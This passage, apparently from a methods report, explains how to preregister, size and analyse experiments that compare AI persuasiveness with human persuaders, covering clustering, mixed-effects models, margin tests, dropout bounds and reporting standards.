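All these experiments used text, the medium that most favours high throughput. A person who types 34 words a minute in a debate can speak at around 150. An AI talking at the same speed would need about two minutes to say its usual 294 words, and most listeners would interrupt. If throughput is the main reason for the AI's lead over skilled humans, that lead should shrink in speech. The tie between coached debaters and the constrained AI supports this prediction, but only indirectly.

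People may also gain from being heard or seen. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rapport, a speaker's standing and physical presence could matter more in courtrooms and negotiations, but add that the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large benefit. One well-powered study found that video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, and another found that attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared people with an AI, so they don't show which would gain more from a change of medium.

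A telephone experiment would be the most useful next step, since fraudsters and fundraisers both rely on calls. Researchers could give every persuader the same number of minutes and let the AI use a synthetic voice. Face-to-face persuasion is harder to equalise because the AI has no body. Putting the human persuader on a screen too would make the medium equal, but it would remove whatever advantage she gets from being in the room. If a threshold concerns AI replacing doorstep canvassers, it is fairer to compare a person at the door with an AI on the phone.

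## Preregistration and sample size

In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, the AI's lead ranged from 8.2 points to zero, depending on which people it faced and whether it had to write at human speed. A researcher who made such choices after seeing the results could largely choose the conclusion. A sufficiently detailed pre-analysis plan removes most of that freedom. To write one, researchers must also work out how many conversations they need.

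### What the plan must fix

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot is better than professional canvassers at changing opinions about policy. The plan needs at least eight entries:

| Entry | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 40 canvassers with at least two years' paid experience, from at least three UK firms |
| Primary outcome | Average of three ratings of agreement with the assigned policy (0–100), given straight after the conversation |
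| AI model and prompt | The version on sale on 1 March, identified by its full version name, with the prompt in Appendix A |
| Bonus formula | £1.15 per conversation for each point of a canvasser's average effect against control, with a minimum of zero per canvasser |
| Exclusions | Persuadees who fail an attention check before the conversation. No canvasser is dropped for poor results |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends after 720 human conversations or on 30 June, whichever comes first. Nobody compares the arms before then |
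| Margin | 3 points |
| Main test | AI average minus canvasser average, adjusted for initial rating and policy and allowing for differences between canvassers, with a 95% confidence interval |

The preregistered plan should give the model's full version name, because two versions sold under the same name can differ by several points. Liu and colleagues recorded theirs as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. The plan should also include a fallback in case the provider withdraws the model partway through the study.

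The preregistered plan should include the bonus formula, because changing it midway would change the human baseline. If the bonus depends on the AI's effect, as it did for the debaters, the plan must state which conversations will be used to calculate that effect.

Exclusions are safest when they are based only on information collected before the conversation. If dull persuaders drive people away and the researchers exclude everyone who left early, the results will omit those persuaders' worst conversations. The researchers should therefore ask persuadees who leave early for a final rating too.

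Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered a complete statistical model for the main test. It predicts each persuadee's final rating from the initial rating, the policy, the arm and the number of conversations the persuadee has already had. It also allows for some persuaders being better than others and some persuadees being easier to persuade. Allowing for differences between persuadees matters because they could return for more conversations. Across the four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

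### Choosing after the results

A developer testing its own model has a stake in the verdict. If its policy requires costly safeguards once the AI beats people by 5 points, it gains from a small gap. Each of the following choices could reduce the gap, and an entry in the plan rules it out:

| Choice made after seeing the results | Possible effect | Entry that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the comparison with elite debaters and leave out the one with random laypeople | Lead falls from 8.2 to 4.6 points | Human reference |
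| Use ratings from months later | Gap falls from 5.6 to 1.5 points | Primary outcome |
| Test ten prompts and report the weakest | AI's effect looks about 2 points smaller | AI model and prompt |
| Drop the bottom quarter of persuaders for "not trying" | Human effect looks about 2 points larger | Exclusions |

The last two figures assume that the prompts are equally persuasive and the canvassers equally skilled, so the changes come only from chance. They also assume 200 conversations per prompt, 18 per canvasser, and a standard deviation of 20 points between conversations. A company selling persuasion software could make the opposite choices and report a much larger lead.

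Prompts are the easiest of these to search through. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that extra configurations cost so little to run that searching among them can become routine and largely invisible. Such searching is harder in persuasion experiments because each conversation requires a paid persuadee. But a developer can first try thousands of prompts on a simulated persuadee, then use only the least persuasive few in the real experiment. Specifying the prompt in the plan doesn't prevent this, so the plan should also explain how the developer chose it.

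Stopping rules guard against false positives from repeated testing. Suppose the AI and the canvassers are equally persuasive, and a researcher tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points during data collection, planning to stop at the first statistically significant result. The chance of wrongly finding a difference rises from 5% to about 14%. Researchers can check results along the way if they use a stricter significance threshold at each check, but they have to set the schedule beforehand.

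Picking the best model from earlier results is legitimate if the new test uses new persuadees. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it had consistently performed best in their previous experiments. They preregistered a single strategy for it, so they could not try several and report the one that raised the most money.

A developer with a complete plan can still run the whole experiment in private and register it afterwards, or register five experiments and publish only one. An outside evaluator who recruits the participants and holds the data can prevent late registration. Selective publication is easier to spot if every registration becomes public after a fixed period, whether or not the developer publishes the results.

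### Evidence that preregistration helps

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) tested whether preregistration changes what researchers report. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, they searched 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result.

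Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking in these trials, which were published between 2018 and 2021. They found significantly less p-hacking in preregistered studies that had a complete pre-analysis plan. Many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to constrain the researchers. A registration that commits researchers only to "compare the persuasiveness of AI and humans" would leave open every choice in the table above.

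This evidence is observational, and researchers who write thorough plans may be more careful people who would have p-hacked less anyway. It is still a good reason to read a study's registration before giving it credit for being preregistered.

Pre-analysis plans also have drawbacks. In his 2015 article *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, Benjamin Olken suggested that in many settings the benefits may be smaller than economists first expected. A thorough plan takes time to write and becomes unwieldy if later analyses depend on earlier results. The case for a plan is stronger than usual for a human baseline, because the main question is a single comparison and the organisation running the test often has a stake in the answer.

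Checking a paper against its plan can be tedious. Barron and Fries (2024) made this easier for readers of *Narrative Persuasion*, their paper on an economics experiment, by writing what they call a populated preregistration. This separate document goes through their two registrations and relates each preregistered hypothesis to the analysis in the paper. A developer could do the same for every entry in its plan and explain each departure.

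Registered reports are a stronger form of preregistration. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they are. This removes much of the reason to search for a striking result. Reviewers can also object to a weak human group while there is still time to recruit a better one.

Journal review of the plan can take months, by which time the AI model may be out of date. One solution is to register a rule for choosing the model, such as "the provider's most capable model on general sale on the first day of recruitment". For a safety threshold, a regulator or outside evaluator could approve the plan instead of a journal.

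### What the two main studies preregistered

Both main studies preregistered their central comparisons, but some of their most interesting findings came from outside the plan:

| Experiment | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| First quiz experiment | Five research questions, two outcomes (compliance and accuracy), and checks such as removing very easy and very hard questions | Decline in compliance over the quiz, and the role of confident language |
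| Attitude experiments | Statistical model and main comparisons | Follow-up after 5 to 10 months |
| Donation experiment | Comparison with canvassers, the AI's strategy, and seven possible reasons for giving | Follow-up after about 4.5 months |

Liu and colleagues call only their first experiment preregistered, and they label comparisons between Claude and DeepSeek as exploratory.

The finding about confident language shows why the label matters. Liu and colleagues tested whether five features of the persuaders' writing could explain Claude's lead: length, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", and two kinds of intensifying words. When they considered all five together, only words of extreme certainty remained significant. Testing five explanations raises the chance of finding one by luck. The pattern also did not appear in the attitude experiments, so it is best treated as a hypothesis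 that a future preregistered study could make its main question.

The follow-up surveys also involved choices, such as when to contact people and whether to pool the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that the attitude result did not depend on who had returned. But the remaining gap is only 1.5 points, so other reasonable choices could change it. A paragraph in the original plan fixing the date and the analysis would have removed this doubt with little effort.

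### How many conversations

The number of conversations an experiment needs depends on how much outcomes vary and how small a gap the researchers want to detect. With equal arms, the number in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the residual standard deviation, meaning the variation in final ratings that remains after adjusting for initial ratings, and $\delta$ is the gap. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points and a gap of 3 points,

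$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 400}{9} \approx 700$$

Halving the gap to 1.5 points would quadruple the requirement to about 2,800 per arm.

A standard deviation of 20 is slightly cautious for attitudes. The confidence interval for the debaters' coaching gain was ±1.5 points with about 1,000 conversations on each side, which implies a standard deviation of around 18. For donations, the interval for the gap between the AI and the canvassers implies a standard deviation of about 43. Donations probably varied more because many people gave nothing or the whole pound. Detecting a 3-point gap in donations would therefore take around 3,200 conversations per arm.

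Collecting initial ratings saves a lot of money by reducing the number of conversations needed. As an invented example, suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.75 with initial ratings. Adjusting for the initial ratings reduces the standard deviation to $30\sqrt{1-0.75^2}$, or about 20. The researchers would then need 700 conversations per arm, compared with nearly 1,600 without the adjustment.

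Detecting a gap of 3 points is also different from showing that the gap exceeds a margin of 3. If the researchers expect a true gap of 5 points, $\delta$ should be the 2 points between that gap and the margin, which again requires nearly 1,600 conversations per arm.

The arms can differ in size. AI conversations need no paid persuader, so researchers can hold more of them and fewer human ones. Doubling the AI arm from 700 to 1,400 conversations reduces the human conversations needed from 700 to about 470. At the £31 per conversation estimated earlier for elite debaters, this saves roughly £7,000, minus the cost of recruiting 470 more persuadees overall. The human arm still needs about 350 conversations, however large the AI arm is.

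A small control arm also saves money, but it makes the estimate of each persuader's own effect less certain. The donation experiment had only 341 people in its control arm, which is the main reason the interval for the canvassers' effect was about ±5 points, while the interval for the gap between the canvassers and the AI was ±3.4 points.

### More persuaders or more conversations

The calculation so far treats every conversation as independent, but conversations with the same persuader are likely to have similar results, which statisticians call clustering. If a canvasser is unusually good, all 18 of her conversations will tend to go well, so they provide less information about canvassers in general than 18 conversations with 18 different canvassers would.

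Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true effects between persuaders, and $m$ the number of conversations each one holds. Compared with using a new persuader for every conversation, the human arm has to be larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For a 3-point gap with $\sigma = 20$ and an AI arm of about 700 conversations, the human arm needs:

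| Spread between persuaders ($\tau$) | Conversations, one per persuader | Conversations, 18 per persuader | Increase | Persuaders needed at 18 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 698 | 712 | 2% | 40 |
| 2 points | 704 | 822 | 17% | 46 |
| 4 points | 725 | 1,199 | 65% | 67 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the 0.7 by pooling their groups of human persuaders. They used it as a cautious substitute for the estimated spread among elite debaters alone, which was zero. But chance alone gives a debater's average over 18 conversations a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, which makes small differences in skill hard to detect. By a rough calculation, the data can't rule out a true spread of around 2 points, so the middle row is a sensible basis for planning.

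If persuaders do differ a lot, extra conversations with the same people soon stop helping. The variance of the human arm's average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{km}$$

where $k$ is the number of persuaders. More conversations per persuader reduce only the second term, while more persuaders reduce both. With 1,000 AI conversations, the smallest gap that each design has an 80% chance of detecting is:

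| Human arm | Conversations | If $\tau$ = 0.7 | If $\tau$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 persuaders, 53 conversations each | 1,007 | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 19 persuaders, 530 each | 10,070 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 56 persuaders, 18 each | 1,008 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 persuaders, one each | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the last column, a study with 19 persuaders and over 10,000 conversations is less able to detect an effect than one with 56 persuaders and about 1,000 conversations. But if persuaders are nearly identical, spreading the conversations over more people hardly improves detection.

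New experts cost money to prepare, so there is a trade-off. If each persuader costs $c_p$ before she starts and each conversation costs $c_c$, the most economical number of conversations per persuader is

$$m^* = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_c}}$$

On the earlier budget, each debater's research cost £240 and each conversation about £16 in wages and bonus. The formula gives roughly 20 conversations per debater if $\tau$ is 4 points and 40 if it is 2. The debaters averaged 18, which is a reasonable choice for a researcher who doesn't know how much debaters differ.

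The calculation also assumes that the persuaders are a random sample of the group the claim is about. The canvassers in the third attitude experiment all came from one firm, so even 200 of them could not show whether another firm trains its staff better. The model plan therefore requires at least three firms.

The AI arm has no equivalent problem if the claim is about one named model, because every conversation tests that model. For a claim about AI systems in general, each model counts as one persuader, so the six models in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments are a small sample.

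The quiz experiment avoided clustering by persuader, since each of its 354 human persuaders talked with only one quiz taker. But each quiz taker answered ten questions, so the answers were clustered by quiz taker. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged each quiz taker's ten answers into a single compliance rate before comparing the arms.

### Planning by simulation or by budget

A formula can be hard to apply when the outcome is a handful of right-or-wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty. Liu and colleagues used a simulation instead:

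1. They ran a pilot with 35 people, who answered five questions each, to estimate how often people would answer correctly.
2. They assumed that AI persuasion would raise compliance by 10% and human persuasion by 5%.
3. They generated 1,000 imaginary experiments in which this was true.
4. They ran the preregistered test for their first research question on each one and counted how often it found the difference.

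They also varied the length of the quiz and found that ten questions per person was an efficient number. In their final calculation, they needed 1,050 participants (750 quiz takers and 300 persuaders) for 90% power to detect a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. The simple formula gives almost the same answer, about 91% power with 300 quiz takers in each persuasion arm. The researchers recruited 1,242 people.

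Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the pilot was too small to show how difficult each question was, but hoped the average would be more reliable. A bigger limitation is that the sample-size calculation covered only overall compliance. The experiment had less power to detect a difference in truthful persuasion, where Claude led by 3.5 points. Judging by the published confidence interval, a true lead of that size had about a 73% chance of reaching significance. After the researchers removed the easiest questions, the chance was only about 53%, so losing significance in that check is weak evidence that the lead wasn't real. A researcher who cares equally about truthful and deceptive persuasion should simulate both and choose the larger sample.

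Hackenburg and colleagues did no formal power calculation. They aimed for around 1,000 conversations per human group, as many as their budget allowed. A sample of that size can detect gaps of 2 to 3 points unless persuaders differ greatly. It was more than large enough for their main question, since the AI led uncoached debaters by 4.6 points, but too small to tell whether coaching had helped by a single point.

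Recruiting as many people as the budget allows is a good stopping rule if the budget is fixed, but not if the funder might pay for another 500 conversations after a disappointing result. The plan should therefore state, before the first conversation takes place, how many conversations the budget will cover and the smallest difference in persuasiveness that the study could detect with that many.

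## Analysing the comparison and reaching a verdict

Researchers record each conversation as a row in a table, noting who talked with whom, which policy they discussed, and how the persuadee rated it before and after. Subtracting the human arm's average rating from the AI arm's gives a rough AI–human gap, but it ignores clustering, which arises because many rows share a persuader or persuadee.

### The statistical model

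The model that Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered for their attitude experiments is a mixed-effects model, which allows for this clustering. Written as a sum, it is

$$\text{post} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{pre} + \text{issue} + \text{group} + \beta_2\,\text{attempt} + u + v + \varepsilon$$

| Term | Meaning | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| post | Final rating, 0 to 100 | The outcome |
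| $\beta_0$ | A starting level shared by everyone | Anchors the prediction |
| pre | Initial rating | People who start high mostly end high |
| issue | One of the ten policies | Ratings drift more on some policies than on others |
| group | The arm, relative to control | This is the persuasive effect |
| attempt | Number of conversations the persuadee has already had | People may grow tired or wary |
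| $u$ | How far this persuader differs from her group's average | Some people are better at persuading |
| $v$ | How far this persuadee's final ratings tend to differ from other people's | Some people are easier to move |
| $\varepsilon$ | Everything else | Luck, mood, a slip of the mouse |

Suppose a woman rates a higher state pension age at 40 and then discusses it with an elite debater, in her second conversation of the study. With invented values for everything except the debaters' effect of 8.3 points, her predicted final rating is

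$$10 + 0.8 \times 40 - 2 + 8.3 - 0.5 + 0.7 - 3 = 45.5$$

If she answers 60, $\varepsilon$ accounts for the other 14.5 points. Replacing the debaters' 8.3 with the AI's 12.9 would raise the prediction by 4.6 points, the AI–human gap.

Issue and group are fixed effects, meaning that the researchers estimate a separate number for each policy and each arm. The persuader and persuadee terms are random effects, meaning that the researchers assume individual differences follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimate its width.

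The model needs random effects for persuaders because each persuader belongs to only one group. If each of the 56 debaters had a separate, unconstrained parameter, those parameters could account for the whole debater effect, and the model could no longer estimate an average for debaters. With random effects, the researchers can estimate that average. Its interval widens if persuaders differ a lot, because a few unusually good or bad ones could then have shifted the average.

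The analysis needs random effects for persuadees because they had 2.7 conversations each on average. Without these effects, the ratings of someone who always rates generously would count as several independent pieces of evidence. The random effects for persuadees and persuaders are crossed, because one persuadee can meet several persuaders and each persuader meets many persuadees.

The model doesn't fully account for repeat participation. The attempt term counts earlier conversations but not who they were with, and someone who has just talked to a fast AI may find a slow human partner dull. When Hackenburg and colleagues looked only at persuadees' first sessions, the AI was still more persuasive. In the donation experiment everyone had a single conversation, so the researchers left out the attempt and persuadee terms and adjusted instead for age, ideology, prior support for the charity, and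 prior willingness to donate.

### Average, percentile and best

The group term compares the AI with the average member of a class. Many readers will take "AI beats elite debaters" to mean that it beats every elite debater, which is a much stronger claim. In between is the claim that it beats a given percentile. If a class has average effect $\mu$ and its members' true effects have standard deviation $\tau$, the AI beats the 95th percentile when

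$$E_{AI} > \mu + 1.64\,\tau$$

The AI led the 43 coached debaters by 4.1 points in their own experiment. What that implies about individuals depends on $\tau$:

| Spread between debaters ($\tau$) | Share of such debaters the AI beats | Lead over the 95th percentile | Chance that at least one of 43 beats the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | Practically all | 2.9 points | Close to zero |
| 2 points | 98% | 0.8 | 58% |
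| 4 points | 85% | −2.5 | Over 99% |

In the middle row, the AI is more persuasive than 98% of coached debaters, but there is a better than even chance that at least one of the 43 debaters is more persuasive than the AI.

That person is hard to find because luck alone gives a debater's average over 18 conversations a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Even if all 56 uncoached debaters were truly 4.6 points less persuasive than the AI, about nine would average higher than the AI.

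Researchers correct for this by shrinking each score towards the class average, using the same formula as for tournament winners. A debater who averages 15 points over 18 conversations, in a class that averages 8.3, has an estimated true effect of 8.4 if $\tau$ is 0.7, or 9.3 if $\tau$ is 2.

Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 such estimates for the human persuaders in their first two experiments, counting coached debaters once before coaching and once after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below the AI's effect of 13.9 points in those experiments. The researchers also calculated that a newly recruited persuader from any class would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI.

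Both results depend on the estimated spread between persuaders. If the model estimates little spread, shrinkage pulls everyone close to the average, and an exceptional persuader with 18 conversations looks nearly average. If the true spread among coached debaters were 2 points, a new coached debater would have a 2% chance of beating the AI, more than twenty times the reported upper limit on that chance.

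The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Three of the 318 persuaders then scored significantly above the AI. The researchers would have expected about 16 to do so by chance, but that figure assumes that every persuader is exactly as good as the AI. If each were only as good as the average for her class, a rough calculation gives about one. Luck could still easily explain three, but the comparison with 16 wrongly makes three look surprisingly low.

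These individual tests could also have missed an exceptional person. For the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over the AI, a layperson with eight conversations would need to be about 18 points more persuasive than it, and a debater with 18 conversations about 12 points more. The evidence that the AI beats the average member of each class is strong, and the evidence that it beats nearly all of them is fairly good, but the claim that it beats the best of them is much less secure. A researcher who wants to test that last claim should retest the top scorers. Detecting a true lead of 3 points over the AI would take about 275 new conversations per person, or 64 hours of chatting.

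A percentile also depends on what the researchers rank. OpenAI calculated o1's percentile by comparing single replies rather than the people who wrote them. Because single conversations vary widely, an AI with a 4.1-point lead would get a better result than a coached debater in only about 56% of randomly chosen pairs of conversations. If persuaders' averages had a spread of 2 points, the same AI would be at the 98th percentile when ranked against persuaders but at the 56th when ranked against conversations.

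### Testing against a margin

Researchers can use a 95% confidence interval to test three different claims about the gap. With a margin of 3 points:

- The AI is ahead (superiority) if the whole interval is above 0.
- It is ahead by more than the margin if the whole interval is above 3.
- The two are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3.

The intervals from Hackenburg and colleagues give a different verdict in each of these cases:

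| Comparison | Gap and interval | Ahead? | Ahead by more than 3? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI and coached debaters | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Constrained AI and coached debaters | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) | Not shown | No | Yes |

The constrained AI, which wrote at a debater's speed and length, passes the equivalence test because its interval is narrow. An estimate of 0.0 with an interval from −5 to 5 would also show no significant difference, but it would leave room for a large lead on either side. The interval for the debaters' gain from coaching (−0.5 to 2.5) is narrow enough to show that coaching made less than 3 points of difference, but not less than 2. (Statisticians usually test equivalence with a 90% interval, so using 95% is slightly stricter.)

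The AI only narrowly passes against uncoached debaters, because the interval starts 0.1 points above the 3-point margin. The result also applies only to the ten policies in the experiment, because the analysis treats issue as a fixed effect. If the true lead over debaters varies between policies with a standard deviation of 2 points (a rough guess from the earlier range of 3.0 to 9.6 points), the interval for policies in general would run from about 2.7 to 6.5 points. The AI would then still be clearly ahead of the debaters, but not clearly by 3 points.

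The coached debaters' result raises the question of who has the burden of proof. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any system that beats such debaters by more than 3 points. The result doesn't prove whether the gap is that large. The developer can therefore release the AI without the safeguards if they apply only once someone has proved that it is, but not if they apply until the developer has proved that the gap is smaller.

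The choice also affects which experiments developers want to run. With a quarter as many conversations, the interval would be twice as wide, from about 0.9 to 7.3. If inconclusive results count in a developer's favour, the developer would save money by running a small, inconclusive study. Requiring proof that the gap is below the margin removes this advantage, so it is the better rule for a safety threshold. When a journal article or advertisement claims that AI outperforms people, whoever makes the claim should have to prove it.

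Multiple comparisons can also complicate the verdict. A claim that AI beats at least one human group needs an adjustment for the number of groups, because with five comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 25%. Hackenburg and colleagues did not adjust their tests this way, but they did not need to for the claim that AI beats all five groups, since that claim holds only if AI wins every comparison.

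### Two figures for the same debaters

The AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters comes from a model that pools the three attitude experiments. In the one experiment the debaters took part in, the lead was 6.0 points. Both calculations use the same debater conversations, so the AI must have done about 1.4 points better in that experiment than it did overall.

Pooling uses more AI and control conversations, which makes the estimate more precise. But the software did not randomly assign persuadees between experiments, and the pooled AI average depends on which models each experiment tested and how often. The single-experiment figure compares people whom the software randomly assigned during the same weeks.

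If a policy's trigger is 5 points, the AI would be below it on one figure and above it on the other. The plan therefore has to specify which figure will decide the verdict before the data exist. The within-experiment gap is the better main test because it rests on random assignment, which is the reason for running the experiment. The pooled figure can serve as a check.

The coached debaters' figure of 4.1 already comes from within a single experiment. The pooled gap between them and the AI is about 3 points, which is about equal to the margin, so pooling would not settle whether the AI beats them by enough.

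### Ratios and differences

Headlines often use ratios, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations. A ratio is tied to the gap $G$ by

$$\frac{E_{AI}}{E_H} = 1 + \frac{G}{E_H}$$

Since the human effect $E_H$ is in the denominator, the ratio becomes huge as that effect approaches zero, even if the gap is tiny. The attitude follow-up is a good example:

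| | AI | Human persuaders | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, straight after | 12.9 points | 7.3 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Attitudes, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points | 1.5 points | 4.8 |
| Donations | 21.3p | 6.6p | 14.7p | 3.2 |

The AI's advantage in changing attitudes more than doubled over those months when measured by the ratio, but shrank by nearly three quarters when measured by the difference. The difference is the better guide, because 1.5 points is a small lead whatever the human effect was.

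The donation ratio is uncertain for the same reason. If the gap stayed at 14.7p, the ratio would be almost 11 at the low end of the canvassers' interval (1.5p) and 2.3 at the high end (11.6p).

A charity would probably care more about total income. If the control group gave 40p on average, an invented figure, people in the AI arm would give about 61p and those in the canvasser arm about 47p. The AI would then raise about 30% more per conversation, even though its gain over the control group was three times the canvassers'. Researchers should state the margin as a difference, and report a ratio only if the human effect is clearly above zero and the ratio has its own interval.

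### People who leave before the final rating

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but researchers can analyse only the people who stay to the end. The totals in Hackenburg and colleagues' paper leave out persuadees who never got a partner or who left before giving an outcome.

Such losses are harmless if they are small or unrelated to the arm. But suppose persuadees who strongly oppose a policy give up on slow human partners and stay with a fast AI. The human arm then loses the people who are hardest to persuade, and the human persuaders look better than they are. If the people who give up would have been easy to persuade, the human persuaders look worse than they are.

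Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much damage unequal dropout could have done. Suppose 90% of persuadees finish in the AI arm and 81% in the human arm:

1. The AI arm has an excess of finishers. Their share is (90 − 81) / 90, or 10%. These people stayed with the AI but would have left a human partner.
2. Nobody knows who they are, so the researchers first assume that they are the 10% with the highest final ratings. Removing them and recalculating the gap gives the lower bound.
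3. The researchers then put those people back and remove the 10% with the lowest ratings, which gives the upper bound.

For a measured gap of 4.6 points, with ratings that vary by 20 points after adjusting for initial ratings, the bounds would be approximately:

| Excess finishers in the AI arm | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 3% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 8.5 |

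An excess of about 12% would bring the lower bound down to zero, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. The method also assumes that nobody would leave an AI but stay with a human, though a persuadee who hates reading 300-word messages might.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated Lee bounds and report that they remained strictly positive. Under the method's assumption, unequal dropout therefore can't account for the AI's whole lead. This supports the claim that the AI is ahead, but doesn't settle whether it is ahead by the 3-point margin, because a positive bound could still be below 3 points. In the table above, an excess of only 3.5% would bring the lower bound down to the margin.

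Dropout is simpler to handle when the outcome is a donation. Participants who leave early give nothing, so researchers can record a donation of zero for each of them and keep everyone in the arm the computer assigned them to.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge the humans in a baseline only if the report describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has two levels of disclosure for human baselines:

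| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many, and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, including likely biases |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and how long they actually spent |

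Reporting incentives is required only for full credit, so a developer can meet the minimum standard without mentioning pay. That is too lenient for persuasion, where paying people a flat fee could account for part of an AI's lead. A persuasion report should also give the bonus formula and how much people actually earned.

The standard's model answer usefully includes experts' ratings of their own effort, with 14 of 15 fictional experts giving themselves 8 out of 10 or higher. Asking persuaders the same question would be easy, although those who hope to be invited back may exaggerate.

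*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws heavily on a 2025 position paper about human baselines by Wei and colleagues. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, they found that many baselines used too few people, and they recommended choosing the sample size with a power calculation. They also objected to claims that a model scores "above human average" that don't define which humans are meant, and warned that evaluators sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money. In persuasion, the equivalent would be to give human persuaders only some of the policies that the AI has to argue for.

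STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full credit for a weak baseline, such as ten unmotivated students paid a flat fee, as long as it describes the baseline honestly.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. Reporting on individual tests was less complete. Counting criteria partly met, the best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the three developers specified what results would have changed its conclusions about its model's capabilities.

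Google DeepMind's original report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not tell how it performed against human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others. The improved comparison was still flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test than Gemini had.

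These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and all three people who graded them had helped write the standard. The grades are also not direct evidence about persuasion tests. Still, they show that even developers with unusually detailed reports left out basic facts about their comparisons.

Some academic papers also leave out details of how they paid participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with help from AI. Nine did not describe a payment scheme, and only 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus.

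Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and enough data to reproduce every reported result, including measures computed from the transcripts. They withheld most of the transcripts because of concerns about privacy and possible use in training, following a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research.

The training risk is real, since the same research group has already used persuasive conversations to train models. But without access to the conversations, outsiders can't check whether a canvasser secretly used a chatbot or whether the automated system counted claims correctly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that an independent third party inspect sensitive material and publish its findings in a statement. Here, the third party should be an organisation other than the institute, because the institute had a stake in the research.

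### A checklist for someone else's baseline

It helps to check whether each fault narrows or widens the measured AI–human gap. Faults that narrow it matter most when a developer claims that its system is below a safety threshold, and faults that widen it matter most when the claim is that AI is superhuman.

| Question | Warning sign | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the humans? | The report calls them experts but doesn't say how it chose them | Wider, if they were weak |
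| What did they earn for one extra point or success? | A flat fee, or pennies per conversation | Wider |
| Did selected persuaders face a fresh test? | The scores used to pick them also serve as the baseline | Narrower |
| Could the humans use a chatbot? | No ban and no technical obstacle | Narrower |
| How did the researchers choose the AI's prompt? | One prompt, with no pilot | Narrower |
| Did the AI, human and control arms run together? | A human arm from an earlier study, or no control | Either way |
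| When did they measure the outcome? | Only straight after the conversation, for a claim about lasting change | Wider |
| Did a dated plan name the comparison and the margin? | A vague plan, or a different main result in the paper | Whichever way suited the researchers |
| Is the claim about the average, a percentile or the best? | An average lead presented as a win over everyone | None, but the claim is too strong |
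| Where does the whole interval lie? | "No significant difference" presented as equality | None, but a real gap may go unnoticed |
| How many people left each arm? | Only a combined dropout figure | Either way |
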